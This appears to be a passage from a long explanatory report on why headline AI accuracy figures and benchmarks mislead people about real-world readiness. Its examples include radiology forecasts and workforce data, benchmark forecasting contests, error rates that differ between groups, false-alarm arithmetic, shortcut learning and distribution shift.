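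How much this matters depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose that a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good. A sensible user then relies on the model only if

b ≥ α / (1 + α)

where b is the chance of a right answer as the user sees it. If a mistake is nine times as costly as a success is valuable, the user should want at least 90% confidence.

The researchers trained a program on their survey to predict people's beliefs, and scored eight language models by how well those beliefs matched the models' actual answers. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With a threshold of 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

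That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. The gap is small, the beliefs are a program's predictions, and nobody used the models for real work. At a 99% threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong, however few there are. GPT-4's low score therefore suggests that people found its mistakes slightly harder to foresee, but it doesn't show that they would have been better off with Alpaca, which made more mistakes.

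He, Shorrer and Xia reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model in which a user either makes a decision alone or hands it to an AI system. The system's choice misses the ideal one by some distance, and the user's loss is that distance squared. Suppose that deciding alone gives the user a loss of 1, and that the user expects the system to miss by only half as much as it really does. If the system misses by 2.2, the user expects a loss of 1.1² = 1.21, decides alone and loses 1. If its developer then improves it so that it misses by 1.8, the user expects a loss of 0.9² = 0.81, hands over the decision and loses 1.8² = 3.24. The user ends up worse off because the improvement is enough to make the user rely on the system, but not enough to make it better than deciding alone. If the miss fell below 1, handing over the decision would be the right choice.

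### A 2026 test of easy and hard mistakes

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are less willing to use a system that fails at easy tasks. In the experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

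People bid less after seeing more errors, as the researchers had predicted. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, with average bids of 23 and 25 cents respectively. The researchers had also predicted that this gap would widen when there were several errors, and it didn't. They expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off at least as much as two additional errors on hard ones, which held in one comparison and narrowly failed in the other.

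This is evidence against a strong aversion to easy mistakes, but it doesn't rule out an effect of two or three cents, which is as large as the effect of two extra errors. Still, easy mistakes seemed to affect beliefs. Participants' general expectations of AI fell more after errors on easy diagrams, and among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test.

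The bids also show that people respond weakly to an error rate even when they have watched every error. When the reward is 50 cents, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25, a difference of 20 cents, but the average bids differed by only six cents. Some of the caution may have been reasonable, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could.

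### What a parity claim invites people to infer

These experiments suggest how a correct claim of human parity could mislead. A person who can transcribe a phone call between strangers can usually also transcribe one between friends, and can tell who is speaking at a kitchen table. Someone who reads that a machine transcribes "as well as a person" may therefore expect it to do those things too. Microsoft's system roughly matched people on calls between strangers, but it did worse than people even on calls between friends.

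People seem inclined to compare a machine's performance with their own. Yin and colleagues found that, after feedback, people tended to trust the machine more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A claim of human parity offers a similar comparison before anyone has tried the machine.

This explanation is an inference, because participants in these experiments saw percentages, scores or answers, not headlines saying that AI had matched people. The survey by Vafa and colleagues also suggests a limit to the explanation, because people generalized between questions that seemed related. A claim about speech would probably raise expectations of other speech tasks more than of reading X-rays. Participants in the trivia study already expected AI to do better than people, so "as good as a person" might have disappointed them.

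The same habit can lead people to underrate a machine. In 2018, one writer dismissed reading software because Alexa couldn't recommend a book. The writer inferred a general lack of ability from one failure, which might be reasonable when judging a human librarian.

### Participants and stakes

The participants in the stated-accuracy experiments were online workers, not officials deciding on a policy or managers buying software. They earned a few dollars and could lose only a small bonus by making a mistake. Rechkemmer and Yin warn that their results may not hold for people who know more about statistics or the task, or for decisions with serious consequences. Yin's ten-cent bonuses had no effect, but this does little to resolve the concern about stakes because the bonuses could add at most four dollars.

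A headline figure could influence buyers more or less than it influenced participants in these experiments. A buyer may have to decide before seeing any results, and the stated figure affected participants most before they received feedback. But an organization can also run a trial on its own material, and participants who saw a machine's results gave them more weight than the stated figure.

Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which participants chose between pairs of systems for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. This task is closer to a purchasing decision. Participants paid most attention to how much data a system had learned from, its maker and its stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the data were relevant to the job.

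## Forecasts and surveys: what people expected and what happened

Some people have forecast what AI would do by a given date, and many of those dates have now passed. The best-known forecast, about radiologists, overestimated how quickly AI would advance. A few years later, forecasters underestimated how well AI would score on mathematics and language tests.

### Hinton's forecast and his advice

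At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind the recent gains in image recognition, would do better than radiologists within five years. A trainee radiologist's essay in The New Republic also quotes his next words, "It might be 10 years", which other accounts often leave out. For example, the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) gives only the five years. Hinton's forecast came due in 2021 or, on the longer estimate, in 2026.

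The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that he found Hinton's argument compelling and that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Looking back, Gans says that Hinton had the expertise to forecast that AI would take over diagnosis from images, but that his advice also depended on things outside that expertise, such as what else radiologists do, how many scans patients would need, and what regulators and insurers would allow.

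In 2023, Hinton predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, according to The New Republic. In a 2025 email to Lohr, he wrote that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and a radiologist together to interpret most medical images within a few years.

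The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't support the advice. Gans puts diagnosis at about a third of a radiologist's working time, so even software that read every image perfectly would have left a lot for new radiologists to do. The software was also still limited in scope in 2025. Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, told Lohr that most tools "look for one thing".

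### Radiologists since 2016

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and employers still can't find enough of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports 7,469 advertised jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Gans puts the 2025 average at $520,000, probably from a different survey, and says this was more than 48% above the 2015 average. At the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models across its departments, the radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to over 400. The CNN article *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) cites a government projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

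Hinton's advice was therefore bad for students. Medical school and radiology training take nine years in the United States, and most radiologists add a year or two of specialist training. Someone who entered medical school in 2016 would look for a first permanent job in about 2026 or 2027, during a shortage of radiologists.

These numbers are much weaker evidence about the technical forecast. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so hospitals would need radiologists even if software read the images better. Demand has also grown, with radiologists' caseloads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is aging and partly because AI tools have made scans faster and cheaper.

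Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine and takes their continued success as a sign that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. That inference goes too far, since most workers have no insurer requiring a licensed human to finish the job. Some hospital managers think rules are now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately, but the article argues that AI isn't ready.

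### Did AI put medical students off?

The New Republic essayist knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Surveys suggest that many more students had second thoughts, but the share depends heavily on the question asked.

*Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest figure. Of 484 students from 19 British medical schools, 49.2% agreed that AI made them less likely to consider radiology, and 27.1% disagreed. In *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology*, about 29% of 352 students agreed with nearly the same statement. But students who never wanted to be radiologists can agree with such a statement without changing any plans.

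The numbers are lower when students are asked about actual choices. Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology* describes a survey of 463 American students. In it, 17.7% ranked radiology first, and 21.4% would have done so without AI. The difference is about one-sixth of the students who would have preferred radiology, but only 3.7% of all students surveyed. Sit and colleagues cite a Canadian survey that also found a loss of one-sixth among interested students. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2023 survey of 281 students, 9.6% said AI would change their choice and 33.8% said it might.

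The fear seems to have faded in some places. RT Medical, an imaging software vendor, summarizes a 2026 survey of 401 Canadian students and residents in which only 2.5% called AI extremely influential in their choice of specialty. But in another 2026 study, *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, 32.1% of the Palestinian students surveyed still expected AI to replace radiologists within their lifetimes.

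Applications for radiology training in the United States rose at first, although they should have fallen if students had acted on these fears in large numbers. A forum post, *Trends in radiology applications over time*, reproduces official counts of applicants to diagnostic radiology: 1,644 in 2016, 1,978 in 2018 and 1,888 in 2021. AuntMinnie's *Radiology fills all available positions on resident Match Day 2023* (2023) reported that every training place in diagnostic radiology for new doctors had been filled. Competition had also become much tougher. According to Radiology Business' *Diagnostic radiology applicants significantly less likely to ‘match’ than peers*, an applicant had to list five programs for a 90% chance of a place in 2014 and 14 in 2022.

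The national totals don't rule out that AI deterred some applicants, because they start from a low point. *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor* (Shi, 2015) reports that radiology had just had its fewest applicants in 15 years, and that 55 of 166 programs had failed to fill their places. That slump came before Hinton's remark, and a recovery from it could hide a loss of applicants to AI. For example, if AI had put off one in six would-be applicants in 2021, there would have been about 2,270 without it, instead of 1,888.

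The number of applicants to diagnostic radiology has fallen since 2023. APDR, the association of radiology program directors, counted 1,981 for 2025, 14.2% fewer than two years earlier but still 15.7% more than in 2020. RT Medical's *Match Day 2026* (2026) counts only applicants who went on to rank a program, and gives 1,741 for 2026, down from a peak of 2,014 in 2023. Francis Deng, a radiologist who follows these figures, suggests in Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) that both uncertainty about AI and the difficulty of getting a place may be discouraging people. Part of the latest fall is not specific to radiology, since APDR reports that the number of applicants to all specialties dropped by 6% in the 2026 cycle. Programs still filled 97.6% of their diagnostic places in 2026.

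### Forecasts of test scores

Underestimates are easiest to document when forecasters gave numbers. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's computer science research group at Berkeley opened a contest to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and each question had $5,000 in prizes. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's predictions with the results.

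| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams at high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2, a video test | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, pictures altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low and too confident, giving results as high as the actual ones almost no chance. The overconfidence was partly due to the website, which limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a prediction without that limit, and the group gave systems only about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50.3% on MATH by 2026.

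The miss on MATH was so large partly because of unlucky timing. The 50.3% came from a system called Minerva, announced on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Timing doesn't explain the error in their longer-term forecast, because they had expected scores to pass 50% only by 2025, and Minerva did it three years early. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected even that much progress, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

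Forecasts improved once people had seen this happen. By June 2023 the best score on MATH was 69.6%. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that his own forecast and that of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were reasonable, while Hypermind's was again far too low on MMLU. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. Forecasts were still 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks.

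None of these questions was about whether a system was ready for a job. Someone can badly underestimate next year's MATH score and still be right that a tutoring company shouldn't rely on the system yet. The benchmark with altered pictures came closest to addressing practical use, because it tested whether a system keeps working when its input changes. It was also the only one of the four on which progress was slower than expected.

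### Old models and current claims

Researchers can also make AI look weaker than it is by testing old systems and writing as if the results applied to new ones. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, gives an example from SQuAD, a test in which systems find answers to questions in a paragraph. In 2017 Jia and Liang added misleading text to the paragraphs, and the F1 score of the best system they studied fell from 81% to 39% on the harder of their two versions. By 2019 a newer system scored 69% on that version, halving the error, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in current systems.

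Bowman then randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. The choice of model could change the conclusion. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analyzed in nearly the same way, scored 96%.

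Ten papers are a small sample, and Bowman found a median lag of two years at another conference later in 2021. He also accepts that careful analysis takes time and that exaggeration is a real problem, and he names Microsoft's claim of parity in translation as a clear case. His main worry is that a company that sees its system working well will have little reason to believe researchers who say it doesn't understand language, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the system harms people.

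Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, looked for the same problem in a much larger set of papers. They found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested named language models on practical tasks, about a third of them in medicine. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They measured the gap with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

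The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap grew by about four points a year. In early 2026, papers still relied most often on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

The 10.45-point median gap depends on an assumption about when researchers ran their tests. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available gave a date, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a known date and a model on the index, it was 3.52 points. The typical paper still tested a model behind the best available, but the gap was perhaps only a third of the main estimate. The gap also matters less to a clinic or school that itself uses a cheaper or older model.

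The wording of the papers may mislead readers more than the choice of model. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested, and this became more common each year. Many models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this reasoning on or off. Only about a fifth of the full papers on such models reported the setting used. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at diagnosis can't tell from the abstract whether the researchers tested a small model with reasoning switched off.

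Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions to have used models further behind the best available, but they found no clear difference, so their audit doesn't show that researchers choose weak models to make AI look bad. They did not repeat any tests with newer models or ask readers what they had concluded from the papers.

### How people who work with AI use scores

People who choose between models for work seem to draw more limited conclusions from benchmarks than those in headlines. *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or related business, and three in policy. All had used benchmarks or decided against using them.

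Participants mostly used scores to compare one model with another, or a new version with the last one, a use that Hardt's comparison of rankings and absolute scores would support. A low score could stop a project, and one research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow". A high score was rarely decisive outside academic research, where an AI team leader said a paper wouldn't get published if it didn't beat the benchmark. A software developer had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark. Another participant got nervous when colleagues proposed doing so, because nobody could know how customers would use the model.

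Several participants had built their own tests instead. A doctoral student working on medical AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't carry over well to the clinic. In speech recognition, however, participants found word error rate useful because it measures something close to what they wanted the system to do.

The interviews are good evidence that some practitioners treat headline accuracy figures with caution, but not that most do. Hardy and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and recommendations from other participants. Nearly all the participants were men, and most built or studied AI. A hospital manager or school official who buys a finished product may lack the skill and time to build a test, and may depend much more on the published score.

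### Tracing a belief to a figure

To show that a headline accuracy figure changed someone's mind, a researcher would need to know what the person believed before and after seeing it, and to rule out other influences. The belief would also have to be about AI doing a job, such as reading X-rays, and not only about the next test result. Researchers could isolate a figure's effect in the experiments on stated accuracy, but they usually can't with surveys and forecasts.

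Headline accuracy figures may not have shaped Hinton's forecast. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he based it on the broader experience that a machine could acquire, not on a benchmark score. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, the radiologist John Mongan says that the people who made such predictions understood computer vision but not radiology, and were writing programs that could tell a dog from a sailboat. This suggests that success with everyday pictures influenced them, but it is Mongan's explanation of other people's thinking.

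The evidence on students is mixed. Sit and colleagues blame AI enthusiasts and the popular media for discouraging them, but did not test this. AuntMinnie's *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?* reports an American survey in which 57% of students got their information about AI from online articles and 44% said that AI made them less enthusiastic about radiology. The survey doesn't show that the articles caused the loss of enthusiasm. In *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology*, students who ranked radiology lower because of AI were more likely to have heard about AI from radiologists, or from fellow students and family.

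A small Brazilian survey came closer to linking AI to a career decision. HealthExec's *More exposure to AI would make med students less uneasy about radiology* describes 101 students in São Paulo, of whom 26 had considered radiology. Eighteen of those had dropped the idea, and 11 of the 18 gave AI in general, rather than any particular result, as the reason.

In a 2022 tournament, people with strong general forecasting records at first gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They raised their forecasts later that year, after Minerva's result. One participant cited Minerva's 50.3% and the 12.7% that forecasters had predicted, and wrote, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" This participant linked a change of mind to a specific score, but the forecast was only about later scores on the same kind of test.

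Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in use at an American hospital. The tools' accuracy on data labeled by experts had raised expectations, but none of the five met them.

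## Why one accuracy figure cannot establish readiness

Those five hospital tools could have fallen short even if every published figure for them was correct. A single accuracy figure combines results for different people and different kinds of error, so readers can't tell from it how well a tool works for a particular group or how often it makes a particular error. It also describes performance only on the test data, which may differ from the data the tool handles in use.

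### Averages over unequal groups

A system's overall error rate is a weighted average:

overall error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

where w is a group's share of the test items and e is the system's error rate for that group. Suppose that a voice assistant misunderstands 5% of commands from native speakers and 35% of those from non-native speakers, and that native speakers gave 95% of the commands in the test. The headline error is

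0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 35% = 6.5%

The headline accuracy is close to what native speakers will experience but much higher than what non-native speakers will. It also gives developers little reason to help non-native speakers, who are the smaller group. Cutting native speakers' error rate from 5% to 4% raises the headline accuracy by 0.95 points. Getting the same gain from non-native speakers would require cutting their error rate from 35% to 16%.

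In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured such differences in three commercial services that labeled faces as male or female. In April and May 2017 they ran the services on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist had classified the portraits by skin type.

| Error rate (%) | Share of portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
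|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 100 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Microsoft's 6.3% depends heavily on who was in the test. In IJB-A, a face benchmark from the US government, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. With that mix and the same error rates for each group, Microsoft's headline error would have been 2.2%. (This is only an illustration, because the IJB-A photographs vary more in pose and lighting, which might have raised every group's error.)

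The gap appeared even in the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent. On those, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else, so the lower quality of some other African portraits can't fully explain the gap. The three companies had not published accuracy figures for this feature on the existing benchmarks, so the study doesn't show that a particular figure misled anyone. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that a company might use an overall result to "justify the market readiness of a classifier". Their numbers describe the services of 2017, not current products.

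### Rare cases and false alarms

When a system looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be wrong even if its accuracy is high. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Prevalence, p, is the share of all cases that are real. Out of N cases, pN are real, and the system catches sensitivity × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it raises a false alarm on (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)N. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, is the first number of alarms divided by the sum of both. N cancels out:

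PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose a clinic uses software with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity to screen 100,000 people for a disease that 0.5% of them have. The software flags 475 of the 500 people who have the disease, but it also flags 5% of the 99,500 who don't, or 4,975 people. Only 475 of the 5,450 people flagged, about 9%, have the disease.

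If the developer had tested the same software on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, 95% of the alarms would have been correct. The software is 95% accurate in both settings, so its accuracy does not show that the share of correct alarms has changed. In the clinic, a program that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, at 99.5%.

Software with a low PPV can still be useful. Only 25 of the 94,550 people it cleared have the disease. Doctors who examined only the people it flagged would find 95% of the cases while seeing about one person in 18. That would help a great deal if the examination is a second look at a picture, but much less if it is a biopsy.

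### The cost of each kind of error

Two systems can make the same number of errors and do very different amounts of harm:

total harm = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

In this invented example, each system checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are ones it should catch.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 80 |
| False alarms | 190 | 120 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |
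| Harm if a miss costs 50 and a false alarm 1 | 690 | 4,120 |
| Harm if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 5 | 960 | 680 |

The first set of error weights might suit a search for tumors, where System B does six times as much harm as System A. The second might suit software that deletes duplicate photographs. System B is the better choice for that task because a missed duplicate wastes only a little storage, while a false alarm deletes a photograph that has no copy.

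An accuracy that is high enough for one task can also be dangerously low for another. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote that 80% might be enough for classifying iris flowers, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat might want 99% or more.

A buyer can sometimes make the more harmful kind of error less frequent by changing the threshold at which a system reacts, but only if the seller allows it. Buolamwini and Gebru complained that the face services had fixed their own thresholds, so customers could not choose which kind of error to reduce.

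### Shortcuts

A buyer who knew the error rates for every group, the prevalence and the costs could still get the wrong answer from these calculations, because the error rates can change. Training rewards a system for using any cue that separates right answers from wrong ones, including cues unrelated to the job.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, much as the one in Mitchell's example relied on rulers. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Testing the program on held-back pictures doesn't expose this kind of mistake, because those pictures have ink on them too. In a clinic that used the program to help make the diagnosis, doctors would not have drawn the ink yet.

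In an extreme case, a program would look only for ink, calling marked lesions cancerous and unmarked ones harmless. If doctors had marked 90% of the cancers and 10% of the harmless lesions in a set of pictures, its accuracy would be 90%. In a clinic where no lesions were marked, it would miss every cancer, but its accuracy would rise to 95% if 5% of the lesions were cancers.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) shows a shortcut forming in an experiment that tied a vehicle's color to its type in the training pictures. Strengthening the link from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy on trucks by 4.2% in a test with the same link but lowered it by 21% in a test without it. Anyone who saw only the first test would have thought the system had improved.

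Large general-purpose models can make such mistakes too. The best vision-language model in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) scored only 37.9% on a test of misleading cues. Because the test focuses on these cues, the score doesn't show how often a model would fail on ordinary pictures.

### Equal scores from different models

A shortcut in the data should affect every system trained on that data in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues found a separate problem, which they call underspecification. Training can produce many models that score equally well on a test but behave differently elsewhere, so the test scores provide no basis for choosing between them.

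"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports an experiment in which the same image-recognition system was trained on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test pictures, the 50 models had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary pictures didn't help predict its score on the altered ones. The size of the variation depended on the kind of change, and the standard deviation was only 0.3 points when the brightness was altered instead.

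The team also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A statistical check suggested that the small number of such photographs, 287, didn't explain the difference. A similar experiment on skin conditions gave a weaker result. Accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain for one skin type, and the researchers call that finding exploratory.

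For a hospital, a good trial of one version is therefore limited evidence about the next, even if the developer used the same data and method and reports the same score. Greater reliability also need not reduce accuracy. One of the models with equal scores may work well on the new camera, but someone has to test them on that camera to find it.

### What a benchmark can stand for

Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks with broad names to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. Grover, a Muppet, walks through an odd assortment of rooms, including one for carrots, until he opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

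"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that no dataset can test "visual understanding" or "language understanding" in general. Any dataset is finite, and somebody chose its contents, often because they were easy to get. A bigger benchmark would cover more, but still not everything. The creators of the language benchmark GLUE picked its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly to avoid licensing problems and complicated file formats. In ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

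The stronger part of the argument concerns how the benchmark tasks were chosen, since a finite test can still provide evidence beyond the tasks it includes. Most people accept a driving test as evidence about roads the learner didn't drive on during the test. But a driving examiner can explain why turning and parking belong in the test, while the makers of these benchmarks had no theory of understanding from which to select representative tasks. Psychologists call the underlying question construct validity, or how well a test measures the thing that people use it to make claims about. Raji and colleagues don't object to benchmarks for narrow, well-defined jobs.

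Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use the theory of psychological testing to work out which assumptions would justify a broader conclusion. Each step away from the test needs its own evidence:

| Conclusion from the score | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The system will do as well on similar items | The test items are numerous, randomly drawn and independent of the system |
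| It will do as well on related tests | Its performance holds up across other data and scoring rules |
| It will do as well at the task in general | The items and the scoring rule reflect the task |
| Someone should use it for a purpose | The decision reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no bad side effects |

Under ImageNet's top-5 scoring, a system gets full marks for an image if one of its five guesses is the official label, even if the other four are absurd, but it gets none for five plausible guesses that miss the label.

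*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language benchmarks, calls for better standards for establishing construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and offers a checklist for benchmark designers.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) makes a related distinction between performance, which is what a system does on an occasion, and competence, which is its underlying knowledge or ability. Equal performance can come from different abilities, as with the ink, but Firestone is more concerned with the opposite mistake of inferring from a failure that an ability is missing. For example, babies drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, but they do know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a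 surface.

Human baselines can be wrong for superficial reasons, as when the second ImageNet annotator overlooked categories on the long list. A machine may also fail for such reasons, for example when it has to choose from a list that lacks a suitable answer.

Firestone asks whether machines resemble minds, but a buyer mostly needs to know how well a system performs. A hospital gains nothing from an ability that its software can't use under the hospital's own conditions. Distinguishing ability from performance does help in deciding what to do after a failure. If the picture format or the list of answers caused the failure, an engineer may be able to fix it, but a missing ability probably requires a different system.

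### When rankings carry over

A benchmark score is still useful outside the test. Systems that did better on the original ImageNet pictures also did better on the new ones that Recht's team collected, and later studies found the same pattern on other data.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. A model's score on the ordinary test was a good guide to its scores on three other sets of real images, two of them taken from videos. Most techniques meant to make models more robust didn't raise their scores on unmodified real images above what their ordinary test scores predicted. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes did, usually by a point or two.

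Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and other kinds of material. They rescaled the accuracies mathematically and measured how closely they followed a straight line with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for none. R² was 0.996 for the new ImageNet pictures and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For pictures from wildlife cameras in new places, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet but only 0.536 among the others.

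Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the pattern by two conditions. First, a better model gets right nearly everything a weaker one does. Among 66 ImageNet models, the chance that the weaker of two models was right and the stronger wrong on a given image was always below 9%, and usually below 5%. Second, the new data isn't too different from the original data.

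The researchers use an invented example to show why the first condition matters. Three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and make their mistakes independently. After a shift no larger, by the researchers' measure, than the one between the old and new ImageNet pictures, their accuracies could be 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model drops to last place because the new material happens to contain more of the items that only the other models got right.

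A newer benchmark for AI agents also has fairly stable rankings. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares how 25 entries ranked on public tasks with how they ranked on hidden ones. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.87, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the hidden tasks were about as hard as the public ones, so this was a milder test than a different kind of work would be.

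### When they don't

A medical model's accuracy at one hospital can fail to predict its accuracy at another. Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer in tissue samples and then tested them on samples from another hospital, where differences in staining and imaging changed how the tissue looked. Models that were 95% accurate on the original test ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital, so a buyer could not have used the original scores to tell which ones would work there.

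The ranking of models can even reverse on new data. Suppose cows usually stand on grass in the original pictures and on sand in the new ones, while camels do the opposite. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on the first set and the worse on the second. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals among models trained on the same tissue samples, and to varying degrees in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed them by comparing too narrow a range of models. The reversal was clearest among models deliberately trained to differ from one another, so it may be less common among ordinary products.

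Wrong labels in the training data can help make accuracy on familiar material a poor guide to accuracy on new material. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested this with handwritten digits whose color hinted at the answer. When few training labels were wrong, models that did better on familiar material also did better on new material, but when many were wrong, those models did worse on new material. In a similar experiment with satellite images, stopping training early preserved the usual pattern, in which the two accuracies rise together.

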